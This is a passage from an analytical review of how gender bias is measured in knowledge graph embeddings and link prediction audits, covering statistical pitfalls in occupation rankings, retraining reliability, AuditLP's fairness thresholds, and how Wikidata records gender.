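A correlation also stays the same if every score doubles or shifts towards "male" by the same amount. An embedding that exaggerated every gap in the data by the same factor would therefore do as well as an accurate one. Garg and colleagues looked for a constant shift in word embeddings by checking where their regression line crossed zero. In the 2018 journal version of their study, they found that in American texts from every decade from 1910 to 1990, even occupations with equal numbers of men and women were closer to words for men. Du and colleagues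 do not report checking for such a shift.

The occupations where the scores and the census disagree might be the best place to look for unfair distortion, but they are hard to interpret because the people in Freebase differ from the 2018 workforce. If "physicist" scores more male than the workforce would predict, the embedding may have exaggerated the imbalance, Freebase may have left out female physicists, or many of its physicists may have worked when few women could enter the field. Comparing the scores with the graph's own counts would help to separate the first explanation from the other two.

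### Adding a survey of stereotypes

A survey could test whether the scores follow what people believe about an occupation beyond who actually works in it. Garg and colleagues did this for word embeddings, using ratings from online workers of how strongly they associated occupations with men or women. The ratings accounted for 66% of the variation in the embedding scores and workforce shares for 45%. In the 2017 version, they put both into one regression. The ratings remained a significant predictor and the workforce shares did not, which suggests that those word embeddings captured stereotypes and not only employment. (The raters may not have been representative of the American population.)

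For knowledge graphs, correlating the scores with people's ratings would not be enough to show that the scores measure beliefs, because beliefs and reality are so strongly correlated. Garnham, Doehren and Gygax (2015), in *True gender ratios and stereotype rating norms*, compared people's ratings of the gender ratio in British occupations with official figures. The correlation was 0.755 for 290 occupations and 0.849 for the 205 with the most reliable figures. A bias score that had a correlation of 0.668 with the workforce's gender ratios, and no further connection with beliefs, would still have a correlation of about 0.57 with the ratings (0.668 × 0.849).

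A useful test would therefore put graph counts, workforce shares and ratings into one regression, and include occupations where these measures differ. Barbers are one example, since people overestimated the share of men among them by more than 50 percentage points. The test would also need more than 38 occupations. Garnham and colleagues worked from a list of 422 English role names that already had ratings, so a larger test could have drawn on that list.

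There would be much stronger evidence of a stereotype in the embedding if beliefs predicted the scores after adjusting for both kinds of counts. Even if they did not, the embedding could still cause harm. *What Do True Gender Ratios and Stereotype Norms Really Tell Us?* points out that beliefs matching reality are "not necessarily benign", and the same is true of a system that gives a female engineer a lower score because most engineers are men.

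The survey's wording also matters. Asking how many nurses are women mostly tests knowledge of the workforce. Kim, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Stimulus Selection Based on Gender Ratios*, found that occupations also evoke beliefs about which gender a job is and isn't appropriate for. Questions about those beliefs would come closer to measuring prejudice, but the answers would still depend on the country. In *Data From the NeFeLaE Project*, a survey of French and Brazilian adults, respondents in one country rated "cook" and "pastry chef" as masculine, while those in the other rated both as feminine.

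## The same measure in thirteen places and with different embeddings

Das and colleagues examined how the results of the update-based measure vary between countries and between embeddings of the same data. The measure moves people's vectors towards "male" or "female" and ranks occupations by how much their scores rise. Its results might reasonably differ between Kenya and the United States, because people in different countries associate jobs with different genders. Differences between embeddings of the same data are harder to explain.

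They trained TransE and ComplEx on a Wikidata graph of 22 million triples and ranked occupations for people from thirteen places (twelve countries and the Arabian Peninsula). They included an occupation only if at least one man and one woman held it, which left 1,886 occupations for the USA and 100 for Kenya.

### No shared occupations in the top 20

Das and colleagues compared the two models by Jaccard similarity, the number of occupations on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 20 occupations that share 10 have a similarity of 10/30, or 0.33.

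For the USA, the UK and Germany, the 20 occupations that TransE ranks as most male in each country had an overlap of 0.00 with the 20 that ComplEx ranks as most male, and the same was true of the 20 most female occupations.

The two models don't always disagree this much. In Fisher and colleagues' Freebase results, the overlap between the top 20 occupations from TransE and ComplEx was 0.43 for female occupations and 0.11 for male ones. Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Das and colleagues' TransE scores triples by distance, while Fisher and colleagues used a dot product. The graphs also differ, and a rule that admits occupations with only two holders includes many rare ones. Bourli required more than 500 holders.

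A list of the 20 highest-scoring occupations out of 1,886 may contain mostly rare ones. Their vectors depend on few triples, so their scores are probably noisier, and noisy scores are more likely to be extreme.

Das and colleagues also tried DistMult, but it was much worse at link prediction, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.23. (The mean reciprocal rank is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct answer, so 1 is perfect.) If DistMult's bias lists differ from the others, the cause may simply be poor training.

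### How much overlap to expect by chance

With longer lists, the overlap varies widely between countries. For the top 80, it is 0.70 and 0.63 for the two genders in Kenya, and 0.01 and 0.05 in the USA. This difference comes almost entirely from the number of eligible occupations, so it is little evidence that the models agree more about Kenyans than about Americans.

Suppose each model picked K occupations at random from the same N. Each occupation on one list would have a K/N chance of being on the other, so the lists would share about K²/N occupations. Dividing by the number of different occupations on the two lists gives

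expected overlap ≈ (K²/N) / (2K − K²/N) = K / (2N − K)

| Place | Eligible occupations (N) | List length (K) | Overlap by chance | Observed overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USA | 1,886 | 20 | 0.005 | 0.00 and 0.00 |
| USA | 1,886 | 80 | 0.02 | 0.01 and 0.05 |
| Kenya | 100 | 80 | 0.67 | 0.70 and 0.63 |

In Kenya, two lists of 80 from 100 occupations must share at least 60, so the overlap cannot fall below 0.60. Random lists would share about 64, and the real ones share 66 and 62, well within the range expected by chance. Lists this long also do little to separate male from female occupations. With ComplEx, the female ranking is the male ranking in reverse, so at least 60 of Kenya's 100 occupations would be on both the male list and the female list.

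The same caution applies to the zero for the USA. Two lists of 20 occupations drawn at random from 1,886 would share none about 80% of the time. The zero rules out strong agreement, but it can't show whether the models agree slightly or not at all.

The top-80 lists are a little more informative. In the USA, an overlap of 0.05 means seven or eight shared occupations, when chance would give between three and four. Random lists would share seven or more only about one time in twenty. The women's lists overlap more than chance predicts in twelve of the thirteen places, while the men's lists overlap no more than chance predicts in eleven. Fisher and colleagues' lists also agreed better for women than for men. This may be because most people in Wikidata are men, so hundreds of occupations are almost entirely male and far fewer are almost entirely female. Tiny differences would then decide which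 of the male occupations come top.

The result in twelve of the thirteen places is weaker evidence than it sounds because the places are not independent tests. They share the same two embeddings and many of the same occupations, so a chance agreement about "nurse" could show up in all of them.

### Differences between countries

Das and colleagues found that the lists for different countries had little in common, and they attribute this to social and cultural differences. There is reason to doubt that explanation, because in ComplEx the bias score does not depend on the person. Das and colleagues appear to have trained each model once, on the whole graph. If so, a step towards "male" ranks any two occupations in the same order for Kenyans as for Americans, and the ComplEx lists for the two countries can differ only because different occupations are eligible.

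That alone is enough to make the lists look unrelated. Suppose all 100 Kenyan occupations are also eligible in the USA and are spread evenly through the American ranking of 1,886. About one of them would be in the American top 20 (20 × 100 / 1,886 = 1.06). The two top-20 lists would share only that occupation, an overlap of 0.03, even if the scores behind them were identical.

With TransE and an ordinary distance, the person's vector does affect the ranking, so some of the variation between countries in the TransE lists could reflect something the embedding has learned about Kenyans or Germans. A researcher could test this by ranking only the occupations eligible in both countries. ComplEx should then give perfect agreement, which would be a check on the calculation. Any disagreement that remained with TransE would not come from eligibility.

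### Rankings by raw counts

Das and colleagues also ranked occupations by the numbers of men and women who hold them, and found that the embeddings' rankings differ considerably from this ranking. They conclude that an embedding algorithm can alter the bias already in the data.

Some deviation was inevitable because the American top-20 lists have no occupation in common, so at most one of them could share more than half its entries with a top 20 based on counts. Noise in a ranking would also make it deviate from the counts, so a deviation is not necessarily a bias that the algorithm added. The size of the deviation also depends on whether the counts are compared as a difference or as a ratio.

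### Noise, or two models with different biases

TransE and ComplEx may disagree because the measure is unreliable and much of each ranking is noise. In that case, nobody should use the rankings to decide what to debias. Or the two models may have learned different associations from the same triples, so that each has a stable ranking of its own. Each ranking can then be useful, but only for the model that produced it.

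A researcher could distinguish between these explanations by training TransE and ComplEx ten times each with different random seeds and comparing all twenty rankings. (A random seed fixes the random choices in training and is unrelated to the seed terms of a bias test.) If the TransE rankings differ from each other as much as they differ from ComplEx's, the disagreement is noise. If each model's rankings agree with each other but the two models still differ, the models encode different associations.

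The result would probably lie somewhere in between, in which case the agreement among copies of the same model limits how much agreement to expect between different models. If the scores from two copies of TransE correlate at 0.5, and so do the scores from two copies of ComplEx, then the scores from TransE and ComplEx would correlate at only about 0.5 even if the two models had identical underlying biases.

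Das and colleagues did not run this experiment. They average some results over three trials, but each trial is a different sample of test triples, not a separate training run. There seems to be no published test of this kind for bias scores on knowledge graphs, although several recent studies have retrained the same embedding models and compared their predictions.

### What changes when a model is retrained

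In *Link Prediction or Perdition*, Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) trained seven models with five random seeds each on extracts from Freebase, Wikidata and WordNet, a database of English words. Overall accuracy hardly changed between runs. For TransE on FB15k-237, the Freebase extract that Keidar and colleagues also used, the mean reciprocal rank was 0.315 with a standard deviation of 0.001.

The individual predictions changed much more. On the same data, two copies of RotatE shared on average only 4.3 of their top ten answers to a query. TransE was the most stable model, with nearly eight in common. Changing one source of randomness, such as the starting numbers or the choice of corrupted triples, had about as much effect as changing all of them. Running the same training with the same seeds on a different graphics card also had about as much effect, so fixing the random seed does not guarantee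 that another laboratory will get the same result.

Méroué and colleagues also found that an entity in one DistMult embedding of FB15k-237 shared, on average, only 5.6 of its ten nearest neighbours with the same entity in another. Bias scores could shift as well, because they depend on where occupations lie relative to "male" and "female". They need not shift as much, though, since "nurse" could swap half its neighbours for other mostly female occupations and keep almost the same gender score.

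An earlier study gives reason to doubt that TransE's bias scores are more reliable than those of other models. In *Predictive Multiplicity of Knowledge Graph Embeddings in Link Prediction*, Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2024) retrained six models and kept only copies whose top-ten accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. They then counted the test queries for which at least one copy disagreed with the original about whether the correct answer belonged in the top ten. On FB15k-237, the share of such queries was highest for TransE (38.5%) and lowest for RotatE (16.3%).

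The two studies used different training settings and different measures. Zhu and colleagues followed only the correct answer, while Méroué and colleagues compared all ten answers. Eight of a model's ten answers can stay the same while the correct one drops out. Neither measure directly shows how stable a gender ranking would be, so the experiment has to use the bias scores themselves.

Zhu and colleagues also found more conflicts for rare entities and relations. The rank correlation between frequency and conflict was −0.35 for relations and −0.11 for entities. This supports the suspicion that rare occupations add noise to Das and colleagues' lists, but the effect looks small for entities.

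Méroué, Gandon and Monnin (2026) provide the best evidence that the models themselves differ. In *Oracle, will I ever learn?*, they trained up to 20 copies each of twelve link prediction methods and grouped the copies by which queries they answered correctly. On FB15k-237, copies of the same model clustered tightly, so TransE and ComplEx differ by more than random variation between training runs, at least in the facts they recover. DistMult and ComplEx were especially close, so a study like that of Das and colleagues would benefit from adding a well-trained DistMult. If the bias scores reflect what the models have learned, DistMult's ranking should resemble ComplEx's more than TransE's.

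Copies of one model still performed very differently on individual queries. Picking the best of 20 TransE copies for each query, in hindsight, raised the mean reciprocal rank from 0.31 to 0.45. So both explanations for the disagreement between TransE and ComplEx are probably partly right, but nobody yet knows how much each contributes.

### The retraining test on word embeddings

In a 2021 study of reliability, Du and colleagues ran the missing experiment on word embeddings. They trained two types of word embedding on three collections of text, with 32 random seeds for each combination. They then scored words for gender using 23 pairs of seed terms, such as "father" and "mother", and three formulas. One of the formulas was RIPA, the projection that closely resembles the update-based measure for TransE.

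Reliability here is the intraclass correlation, which is close to 1 when nearly all the variation in scores comes from real differences between the things scored and close to 0 when nearly all of it comes from retraining. Most words and most seed pairs scored above 0.6, which is moderate or better by the usual convention. The share of words below 0.5 was tiny in every case, though higher in the full vocabulary (0.1%) than among 10,000 common words (0.01%).

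This is encouraging for knowledge graphs, since the scores have much the same form, but it may not carry over. The type of embedding alone explained 18% of the variation in reliability between words, and TransE and ComplEx differ more from both types of word embedding than those two types differ from each other. The choice among the three formulas hardly affected how stable the scores were under retraining, although the formulas often gave conflicting results.

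Researchers can also check a word embedding test by changing the gender pair, for example from "she" and "he" to "woman" and "man". *Robustness and Reliability of Gender Bias Assessment in Word Embeddings* (2020) found that a word's score depends heavily on the choice of pair, and even on whether the word is singular or plural. Knowledge graphs mostly do not allow this check. Wikidata has no near-synonyms for "male" and "female", so an oddity in either vector is difficult to detect without retraining.

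### Averaging over several copies

If retraining changed the scores a lot, averaging would help. When Zhu and colleagues combined the rankings of ten copies by vote, the share of queries with conflicting predictions fell by between 66% and 78%. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) similarly reports that language models' scores for cognitive biases varied moderately across three random seeds, but that their averages correlated strongly with the original models' scores.

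Bias scores are easy to average because each copy gives every occupation a single number, so the vectors need not line up. If the copies' errors are independent, averaging ten copies cuts the random error to about a third. Averaging across different models is riskier because their scores are on different scales. Even the direction of a difference between models can depend on the geometry of the vectors. *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (2026) audited text embeddings for recruitment and found that one difference in gender bias between models was unstable, and sometimes reversed, when the average vector was subtracted from every vector or the main directions that the vectors shared were removed.

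At the training speed of the census study, training TransE ten times would take less than seven hours on one graphics card. The spread of the ten scores would give each occupation a margin of error, which none of the published occupation rankings has.

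## Bias in predicted occupations: audits of link prediction

To test whether an embedding's predictions treat women or men worse, a researcher can hide facts about people's jobs, have a program predict them and compare its error rates for the two groups. A score computed from the embedding's vectors doesn't show this. Error rates also mean the same thing for every model, while the size of a vector score depends on the formula. In *Social Biases in Knowledge Representations of Wikidata*, Das, Soni and colleagues (2025) ran a large test of this kind, AuditLP, on data from twenty countries and the Arabian Peninsula.

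### How AuditLP works

For each occupation in a region, the researchers remove the occupation triple of half the people who hold it, keeping the ratio of men to women the same. They then train an embedding on the remaining triples, using one of four models: TransE, DistMult, CompGCN or GeKC. CompGCN is a neural network that builds an entity's vector from those of its neighbours, and GeKC turns an embedding into a model that can generate triples.

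A small neural network makes the final yes-or-no prediction from the embedding's vectors for the person, the relation and the occupation. It is trained on 80% of the hidden cases, mixed with an equal number of people who do not have the job, and tested on the remaining 20%.

The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of people with the job for whom the network answers yes. The false positive rate is the share of people without the job for whom it also answers yes. Equal opportunity requires the same true positive rate for both groups:

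P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, man) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, woman)

Here y is 1 if the person has the job and ŷ is 1 if the network predicts it. Equalised odds is stricter and requires the false positive rates to match as well. These are the averages over all occupations and regions:

| Model | True positives, men | True positives, women | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
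| DistMult | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| CompGCN | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| GeKC | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The gaps are small except for GeKC, and CompGCN has none. No average gap between people aged 19 to 45 and people aged 60 to 90 exceeds 0.04. Opposite gaps in different occupations can cancel in these averages, so the researchers also sorted each region's occupations one by one.

### Less accurate for women, or associated with men

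An occupation counts as male-biased if the true positive rate for men exceeds the rate for women by at least a threshold. If the two rates are equal, the classification depends on the false positive rates. The same rule with men and women swapped defines female-biased occupations. An occupation is neutral if the gaps in both true and false positive rates are below 0.01.

This rule merges two different faults. A model may know less about women, so that it makes more mistakes of both kinds about them. Or it may associate the job with men, so that it says yes to men too readily and to women too rarely. Invented rates for one occupation show the difference:

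| Fault | True positives, men | True positives, women | False positives, men | False positives, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate for women | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Associated with men | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

AuditLP labels both occupations male-biased because it ignores false positives once the true positive rates differ. Most vector scores in earlier studies were meant to measure the second fault. In the published averages for TransE and DistMult, women have fewer true positives and more false positives than men, which looks more like the first fault.

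The thresholds are also a problem. Das, Soni and colleagues set the gender threshold one standard deviation below the mean gap across all occupations, but the age threshold one standard deviation above the mean. They do not say whether they first take the absolute values of the gaps. If they do not, the gender threshold is probably negative, and an occupation with equal rates could count as both male-biased and female-biased.

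Dropping the signs avoids this, but the gender threshold is then very low. If the true rates were equal in every occupation and the gaps were only normally distributed noise, about 85% of occupations would still pass the gender threshold, and about 16% would pass the age threshold. The number of occupations counted as gender-biased is therefore weak evidence of bias unless the gaps are much larger than chance would produce.

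### How few women reach the test

Chance strongly affects these results, because an occupation needs only two men and two women in a region to qualify. Half of the holders are hidden and a fifth of those are used for testing, so the test set contains a tenth of all holders. For an occupation with two women, that is 0.2 women on average, so the test set usually contains none and the true positive rate for women is undefined.

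A larger occupation does not help much. Take one with 200 men and 20 women, which leaves about 20 men and 2 women to test. Suppose the network finds any holder with a probability of 0.9, regardless of gender, and that it finds 18 of the 20 men. The women's rate can only be 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Women found | Probability | Men's rate minus women's rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 81% | −0.10 | female-biased |
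| 1 of 2 | 18% | 0.40 | male-biased |
| 0 of 2 | 1% | 0.90 | male-biased |

Although the network treats everyone alike, the occupation cannot be labelled neutral if the threshold is 0.10 or lower. With a higher threshold, it usually gets no label. An occupation needs about a hundred women in the region to have even ten in the test set. Das, Soni and colleagues report that "real estate broker" is male-biased in the USA and that "alpine skier" is female-biased in France, Germany and Spain. Without the number of women behind each label, it is hard to know which of these results would hold under a different random split.

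### The Global North and the Global South

Das, Soni and colleagues' main claim is that grouping regions by their patterns of occupational bias roughly reproduces the division between the Global North and the Global South. For each region, they count the occupations in five categories: male-biased by true positives, male-biased by false positives, female-biased by true positives, female-biased by false positives, and neutral. They then group regions with similar counts. With TransE, for example, Brazil, Egypt, India, Nigeria, South Africa, Turkey and the Arabian Peninsula form one group.

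The profiles are sums, so they grow with the number of occupations. Suppose region A has 500 male-biased, 300 female-biased and 200 neutral occupations. Region B has 50, 30 and 20, the same pattern at a tenth of the scale. Region C has 30, 50 and 20, so it leans the other way. The distance between the profiles of A and B is 555, and the distance between B and C is 28. A method that groups by distance would put B with C, although B has the same pattern of bias as A.

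The researchers do not say whether they rescaled the profiles or which similarity measure they used for the grouping. They note that regions with many triples, such as the USA and Germany, have occupations in almost every category, while smaller ones do not. Rescaling would remove only part of the problem. Small regions have fewer people per occupation, so their rates are noisier and more often exactly equal, which changes the mix of categories as well as the totals.

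Some of the exceptions fit this explanation. New Zealand is rich but small, and both CompGCN and GeKC put it in the group that Das, Soni and colleagues interpret as the Global South. CompGCN puts Brazil in the North. But GeKC puts Spain in the South, although Spain is not poor and presumably has plenty of Wikidata entries.

To support their interpretation, the researchers show that the groups differ in wealth, human development and cultural distance from the USA. With TransE, average GDP per head is about $44,800 in the first northern group and $11,800 in the southern one. But Wikidata tends to cover rich countries more thoroughly, so groups that reflected only coverage would probably differ in the same way.

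Das, Soni and colleagues are also surprised that four such different models give much the same division, and they take this as a sign of something universal. But all four models learn from the same triples, and the same kind of network makes the predictions. *Structural Bias Beyond Homophily* (2026), a study of link prediction on artificial graphs with controlled structure, found that the shape of the graph strongly determines fairness results for every model it tested, so the agreement may come from the shared data. A direct test would be to cut the American data at random to the size of the Nigerian data and see which group the USA then joins.

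The list of occupations with opposite biases in North and South is the weakest part of the study. The researchers suggest that men in the North and women in the South lean towards "intellectually driven" jobs, such as businessperson and photographer. In the TransE results, however, both of these occupations and "physician" appear on the list for male bias in the North and female bias in the South, and also on the reverse list. This can happen because an occupation is listed if it leans one way in at least one northern country and the other way in at least one southern country. The researchers also infer which jobs people want from differences in error rates, which don't measure preferences.

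### Adding a language model

AuditLP tests only embeddings learned from triples. Schwertmann and colleagues compared such embeddings with a system that also uses text. They trained TransE, DistMult and RotatE on a set they built of 3 million Wikidata facts about people. They also trained two variants of SimKGC, which uses the language model BERT to turn the opening section of each entity's Wikipedia article into a vector. They took each system's top-ranked occupation as its prediction.

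Their headline finding is that the systems with a language model are more biased. Broken down by gender, recall gives a different impression:

| System | Recall, men | Recall, women | Published gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| DistMult | 0.109 | 0.108 | 0.001 |
| RotatE | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| SimKGC, first variant | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| SimKGC, second variant | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.12 |

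The embeddings have small gaps because they miss nearly everyone's occupation. SimKGC has larger gaps, but they favour women, and it finds women's occupations about four to eight times as often as the embeddings do. A woman whose job is missing from the graph would therefore be better off with SimKGC, even though its larger gaps make it count as more biased. Schwertmann and colleagues note the embeddings' poor recall and the advantage for women, but in their conclusion they still rank the systems by the size of the gap.

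That advantage is uncertain. The test covers 871 men and 149 women, and the women include six lawyers, one footballer and no screenwriters. Recall is an average over nine occupation classes with equal weight, so whether the system recognises the one female footballer changes the women's average by about 0.11, almost as much as the largest gap in the table, 0.12.

The published gaps also seem to depart from the formula, which averages the absolute gaps for each occupation. They match the difference between average recall for men and for women, in which gaps in opposite directions cancel. If recall were 0.2 higher for male lawyers and 0.2 higher for female poets, the formula would give an average gap of 0.2 over these two occupations, but the difference between the averages would be zero. DistMult could therefore have substantial gaps in single occupations despite its published gap of 0.001.

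### Small gaps from weak predictions

A model can also achieve a small gap by making the same guess for everyone, and Sasaki's benchmark seems to contain an example. Its graph neural networks classify people rather than predict links, but the task is close to predicting an occupation. In the Wikidata version, the network predicts whether a person is a politician from their other attributes and their links to relatives and other people.

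In the labelled data, 77% of the 70,041 men are politicians, compared with 21% of the 15,684 women. A classifier that made no mistakes would reproduce this gap of 56 percentage points, so it would violate demographic parity even though it satisfied equal opportunity.

About 66.8% of all these people are politicians, so a program that always answered "politician" would be right 66.8% of the time. These are Sasaki's results for one standard network, with and without two methods meant to make it fairer:

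| Method | Accuracy | Demographic parity gap (points) | Equal opportunity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness method | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| FairGNN | 66.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FairSIN | 73.0% | 21.1 | 13.7 |

FairGNN is slightly less accurate than always giving the same answer, so it probably calls nearly everyone a politician. That would give men and women almost the same rates whatever their real jobs, which would explain why the model looks almost perfectly fair. FairSIN makes better predictions but has much larger gaps. Across all the combinations Sasaki tried on this graph, the demographic parity gap had a correlation of 0.87 with a standard measure of accuracy. Some of that trade-off is unavoidable with such data. FairSIN's larger equal opportunity gap is a better reason for concern, because a more accurate model need not have one.

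### Why the order of predictions matters

AuditLP's yes-or-no test is much easier than real link prediction, in which a model has to compare all the possible occupations. A false positive rate of 0.15 may be tolerable when half the test cases are true, but if the same rate held for a person with 1,000 candidate occupations, the network would accept about 150 wrong ones. Systems therefore rank the candidates and use only the top of the list, and the false positive rate does not show which occupation ranks first.

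Mattos and colleagues develop this objection for links between people, such as suggested friendships. The usual test compares links within groups to links between groups. It counts pairs of men and pairs of women together, so a surplus of male pairs can hide a shortage of female ones. It also gives the same result however the links are ordered.

They propose to measure the whole ranking with a formula from research on search engines, the normalised discounted KL divergence:

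NDKL = (1/Z) Σₖ D(π̂ₖ ‖ π) / log₂(k + 1)

Here π is the mix of groups in the original graph and π̂ₖ is the mix among the first k results. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same and grows as they differ more. Dividing by log₂(k + 1) gives the top places more weight, and Z makes the weights add up to 1.

The formula would carry over to occupations. Suppose a graph has equal numbers of male and female chemists, and two models each list ten likely chemists, five men and five women. One list alternates between men and women, starting with a man, and the other puts all the men first. The share of women is 50% in both, but the NDKL is 0.16 for the first list and 0.48 for the second. (The alternating list does not reach zero because the first place has to go to somebody.)

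Mattos and colleagues tested the measure, NDKL, on social and credit networks, not on knowledge graphs. It compares the mix of groups in a model's predictions with the mix already in the graph. *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, the replication of their study, warns that if the original mix reflects historical bias, a low NDKL only means that the model reproduces that bias. In a graph with nine male engineers for every female engineer, a list that kept this ratio throughout would score well. The measure can detect when a model amplifies bias, but people still have to decide whether the graph's own mix is acceptable.

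### Whether vector scores predict biased output

Unlike vector scores, output tests require labelled people in every group, so it would be convenient if vector scores predicted the results of output tests. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this for word embeddings on hundreds of models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*. They made embeddings more or less biased by resampling the training text or by moving word vectors closer together or further apart. After each change, they measured the embedding's bias with WEAT and trained an application on it, either to identify whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. They measured the application's bias as the gap in precision or recall between groups.

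No relationship held throughout. For pronouns, word2vec showed a moderate positive correlation, but fastText, which also uses fragments of words, showed none. For English hate speech, the correlation with the recall gap was positive with one method of changing the bias and negative with the other. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues advise against using WEAT to measure progress in debiasing.

Part of the failure may come from comparing different biases. Katô and Miyao (2024) point out in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* that one WEAT test concerned mathematics and the arts, while the pronoun test concerned professions. When they took the WEAT words from the application's test data, they found moderate to high correlations for some applications and little or none for others.

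Evidence from language models is similarly mixed. *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) tested five models on inferring people's jobs from biographies, a task close to occupation prediction. Scores from a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with the bias in the results, while scores from another popular test correlated less strongly. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) found a strong correlation that disappeared when the vector score came from a different dataset than the application's. The two kinds of measure seem able to agree, but this has to be checked for each combination of data and task.

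Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment for knowledge graph embeddings. There is some reason to expect a better result, because the update-based score is a change in the scores the model uses for prediction. But a gap in true positive rates also depends on everything else the vectors encode about real men and women, and AuditLP adds a separate network that may use the gender direction differently.

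AuditLP would be a convenient place to try it. A researcher could compute the update-based score from its trained embeddings for every occupation with at least a hundred women, then correlate the scores with the gaps in true and false positives. Repeating this on copies of the embeddings with more or less bias, as Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did, would show whether lowering the score also narrows the gaps.

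### From knowledge graphs into language models

Fisher and colleagues warned in 2019 that bias in knowledge graph embeddings could spread to language models that take them as input, but they did not test this. The closest test is in *Knowledge-Enhanced Language Models Are Not Bias-Proof* (Kraft and Soulier, 2024), which compares the language model RoBERTa with KEPLER and CoLAKE, two models that combine RoBERTa with facts from Wikidata.

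Adding Wikidata facts to RoBERTa did not remove its bias. The average probability of stereotyped associations stayed about the same on two of three measures, and gender gaps in performance remained on a task that needs factual knowledge. Kraft and Soulier use these results to challenge the assumption that structured knowledge makes a model more objective. But RoBERTa had these biases before the facts were added, so the results are not evidence that bias passed from the graph into the model.

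Newer systems often look up information when they answer a question instead of learning it in training. *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases* (2025) varied the documents a system could look up. Every language model tested showed more gender bias with stereotyped documents and less with documents that contradicted the stereotype. This is much better evidence of transfer, because only the documents changed.

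The search step can add bias too. *Fairness Testing in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied small language models and found that changing an irrelevant demographic detail in the input led to a fairness violation at the search step in 28.5% of cases. Details about race had the most effect, followed by sexual orientation, gender and age.

Both studies used text documents, so they make transfer from knowledge graphs plausible but do not demonstrate it. Bias may also reach applications by a different route from the one Fisher and colleagues had in mind. A language model that looks up Wikidata facts as text never uses a TransE vector, so debiasing the vector for "engineer" would not change its answers. Those answers would still be affected by which women Wikidata includes and which of their occupations it lists.

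## Whom the seed terms leave out: gender and ethnicity in Wikidata

A bias test on a knowledge graph embedding can compare only groups that exist as categories in the graph. In Wikidata, this leaves out many people. Its editors have recorded a gender for most people but an ethnicity for only about one in eighty, and nearly every recorded gender is male or female. Researchers have narrowed the tests further. Kraft and Usbeck found that every study in their 2022 survey that measured bias against a demographic group treated gender as binary, and that occupation was by far the most common attribute. AuditLP, a large 2025 test of link prediction, also used only men and women.

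### The "sex or gender" property

Wikidata stores gender with the relation "sex or gender" (P21). Its value is an entity, such as "female" or "non-binary", and one person can have several values. Wikidata has a list of allowed values, but the list only helps editors find possible errors afterwards and doesn't stop anyone from entering something else.

The list has grown a great deal. When editors created the property in February 2013, they allowed male, female, intersex and unknown. Moore Library's *Wikidata and Gender* (2017) gives the number of acceptable values as exactly six. By December 2021 there were 40, as Metilli and Paolini (2023) report in *Non-Binary Gender Representation in Wikidata*, and 31 values were in use. An earlier version of Metilli and Paolini's chapter has the number of uses for each. These are some of them (a few belong to fictional characters):

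| Value | Uses in December 2021 |
|---|---|
| male | 5,741,522 |
| female | 1,825,280 |
| transgender female | 1,125 |
| non-binary | 510 |
| transgender male | 295 |
| intersex | 133 |
| genderfluid | 43 |
| agender | 27 |
| cisgender female | 21 |
| hijra (a South Asian gender identity) | 1 |

Wikidata usually gives trans women a separate gender value, while nearly all other women are listed as "female". *Modelling Gender Diversity* criticises this as a form of othering. If a trans woman's triple points to "transgender female", a bias test that uses "female" as its seed does not count her as a woman, and her triple does not help to train that seed's vector. Binary tests therefore leave out many trans people as well as non-binary people.

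### Disputes among editors, and gender added by bots

Editors have argued about the property since it began. It was first called "gender" in English, but its Italian, Portuguese and Czech names referred to sex. In December 2013 editors settled this by merging the two under the name "sex or gender", which made it unclear what to enter for someone whose gender differs from the sex assigned at birth. When the American whistleblower Chelsea Manning came out as a trans woman in August 2013, editors repeatedly reversed each other's changes to her name and gender. In 2014 an editor changed the classification so that "transgender female" was no longer a kind of "female", and for two years a search for all women left out everyone with that value.

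There is still no agreement on when to use the property. *Wikidata and Gender Equity in Publishing* suggests that some readers may decide it does not belong in a project that respects people's autonomy.

Most of the early gender data came from bots. Metilli and Paolini count at least seven in the first two years. The bots took gender from Wikipedia categories and library databases, but also inferred it from first names and the pronouns in Wikipedia articles. By June 2015, 93.8% of people in Wikidata had a recorded gender. Metilli, Melis and colleagues (2024) report in *Do you care about my gender?* that more than nine million people were assigned a gender over ten years, and that the process introduced significant errors.

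These errors were systematic. A bot that marks everyone called Alice as female mislabels the occasional man and every non-binary person with that name. The small number of non-binary people in Wikidata is therefore partly a result of how the gender data was added. Bias tests nevertheless treat the labels as facts, both in counting men and women and in training the seed vectors.

### Newer counts by gender

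Kronk (2026), in *Initial Evaluation of Potential Bias in Coverage of Humans in Wikidata*, analysed records of 6.5 million people downloaded in August 2026. The table compares the results with the older figures that Kraft and Usbeck cite, as shares of everyone in the data:

| Recorded gender | Figures from 2022 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 70% | 57.2% |
| Female | 20% | 23.0% |
| Another value | under 1% | 0.02% |
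| None | about 10% | 19.7% |

Among people with a recorded gender, 28.7% are women. The share was about 24% in Metilli and Paolini's counts from April 2022, so coverage of women seems to be improving.

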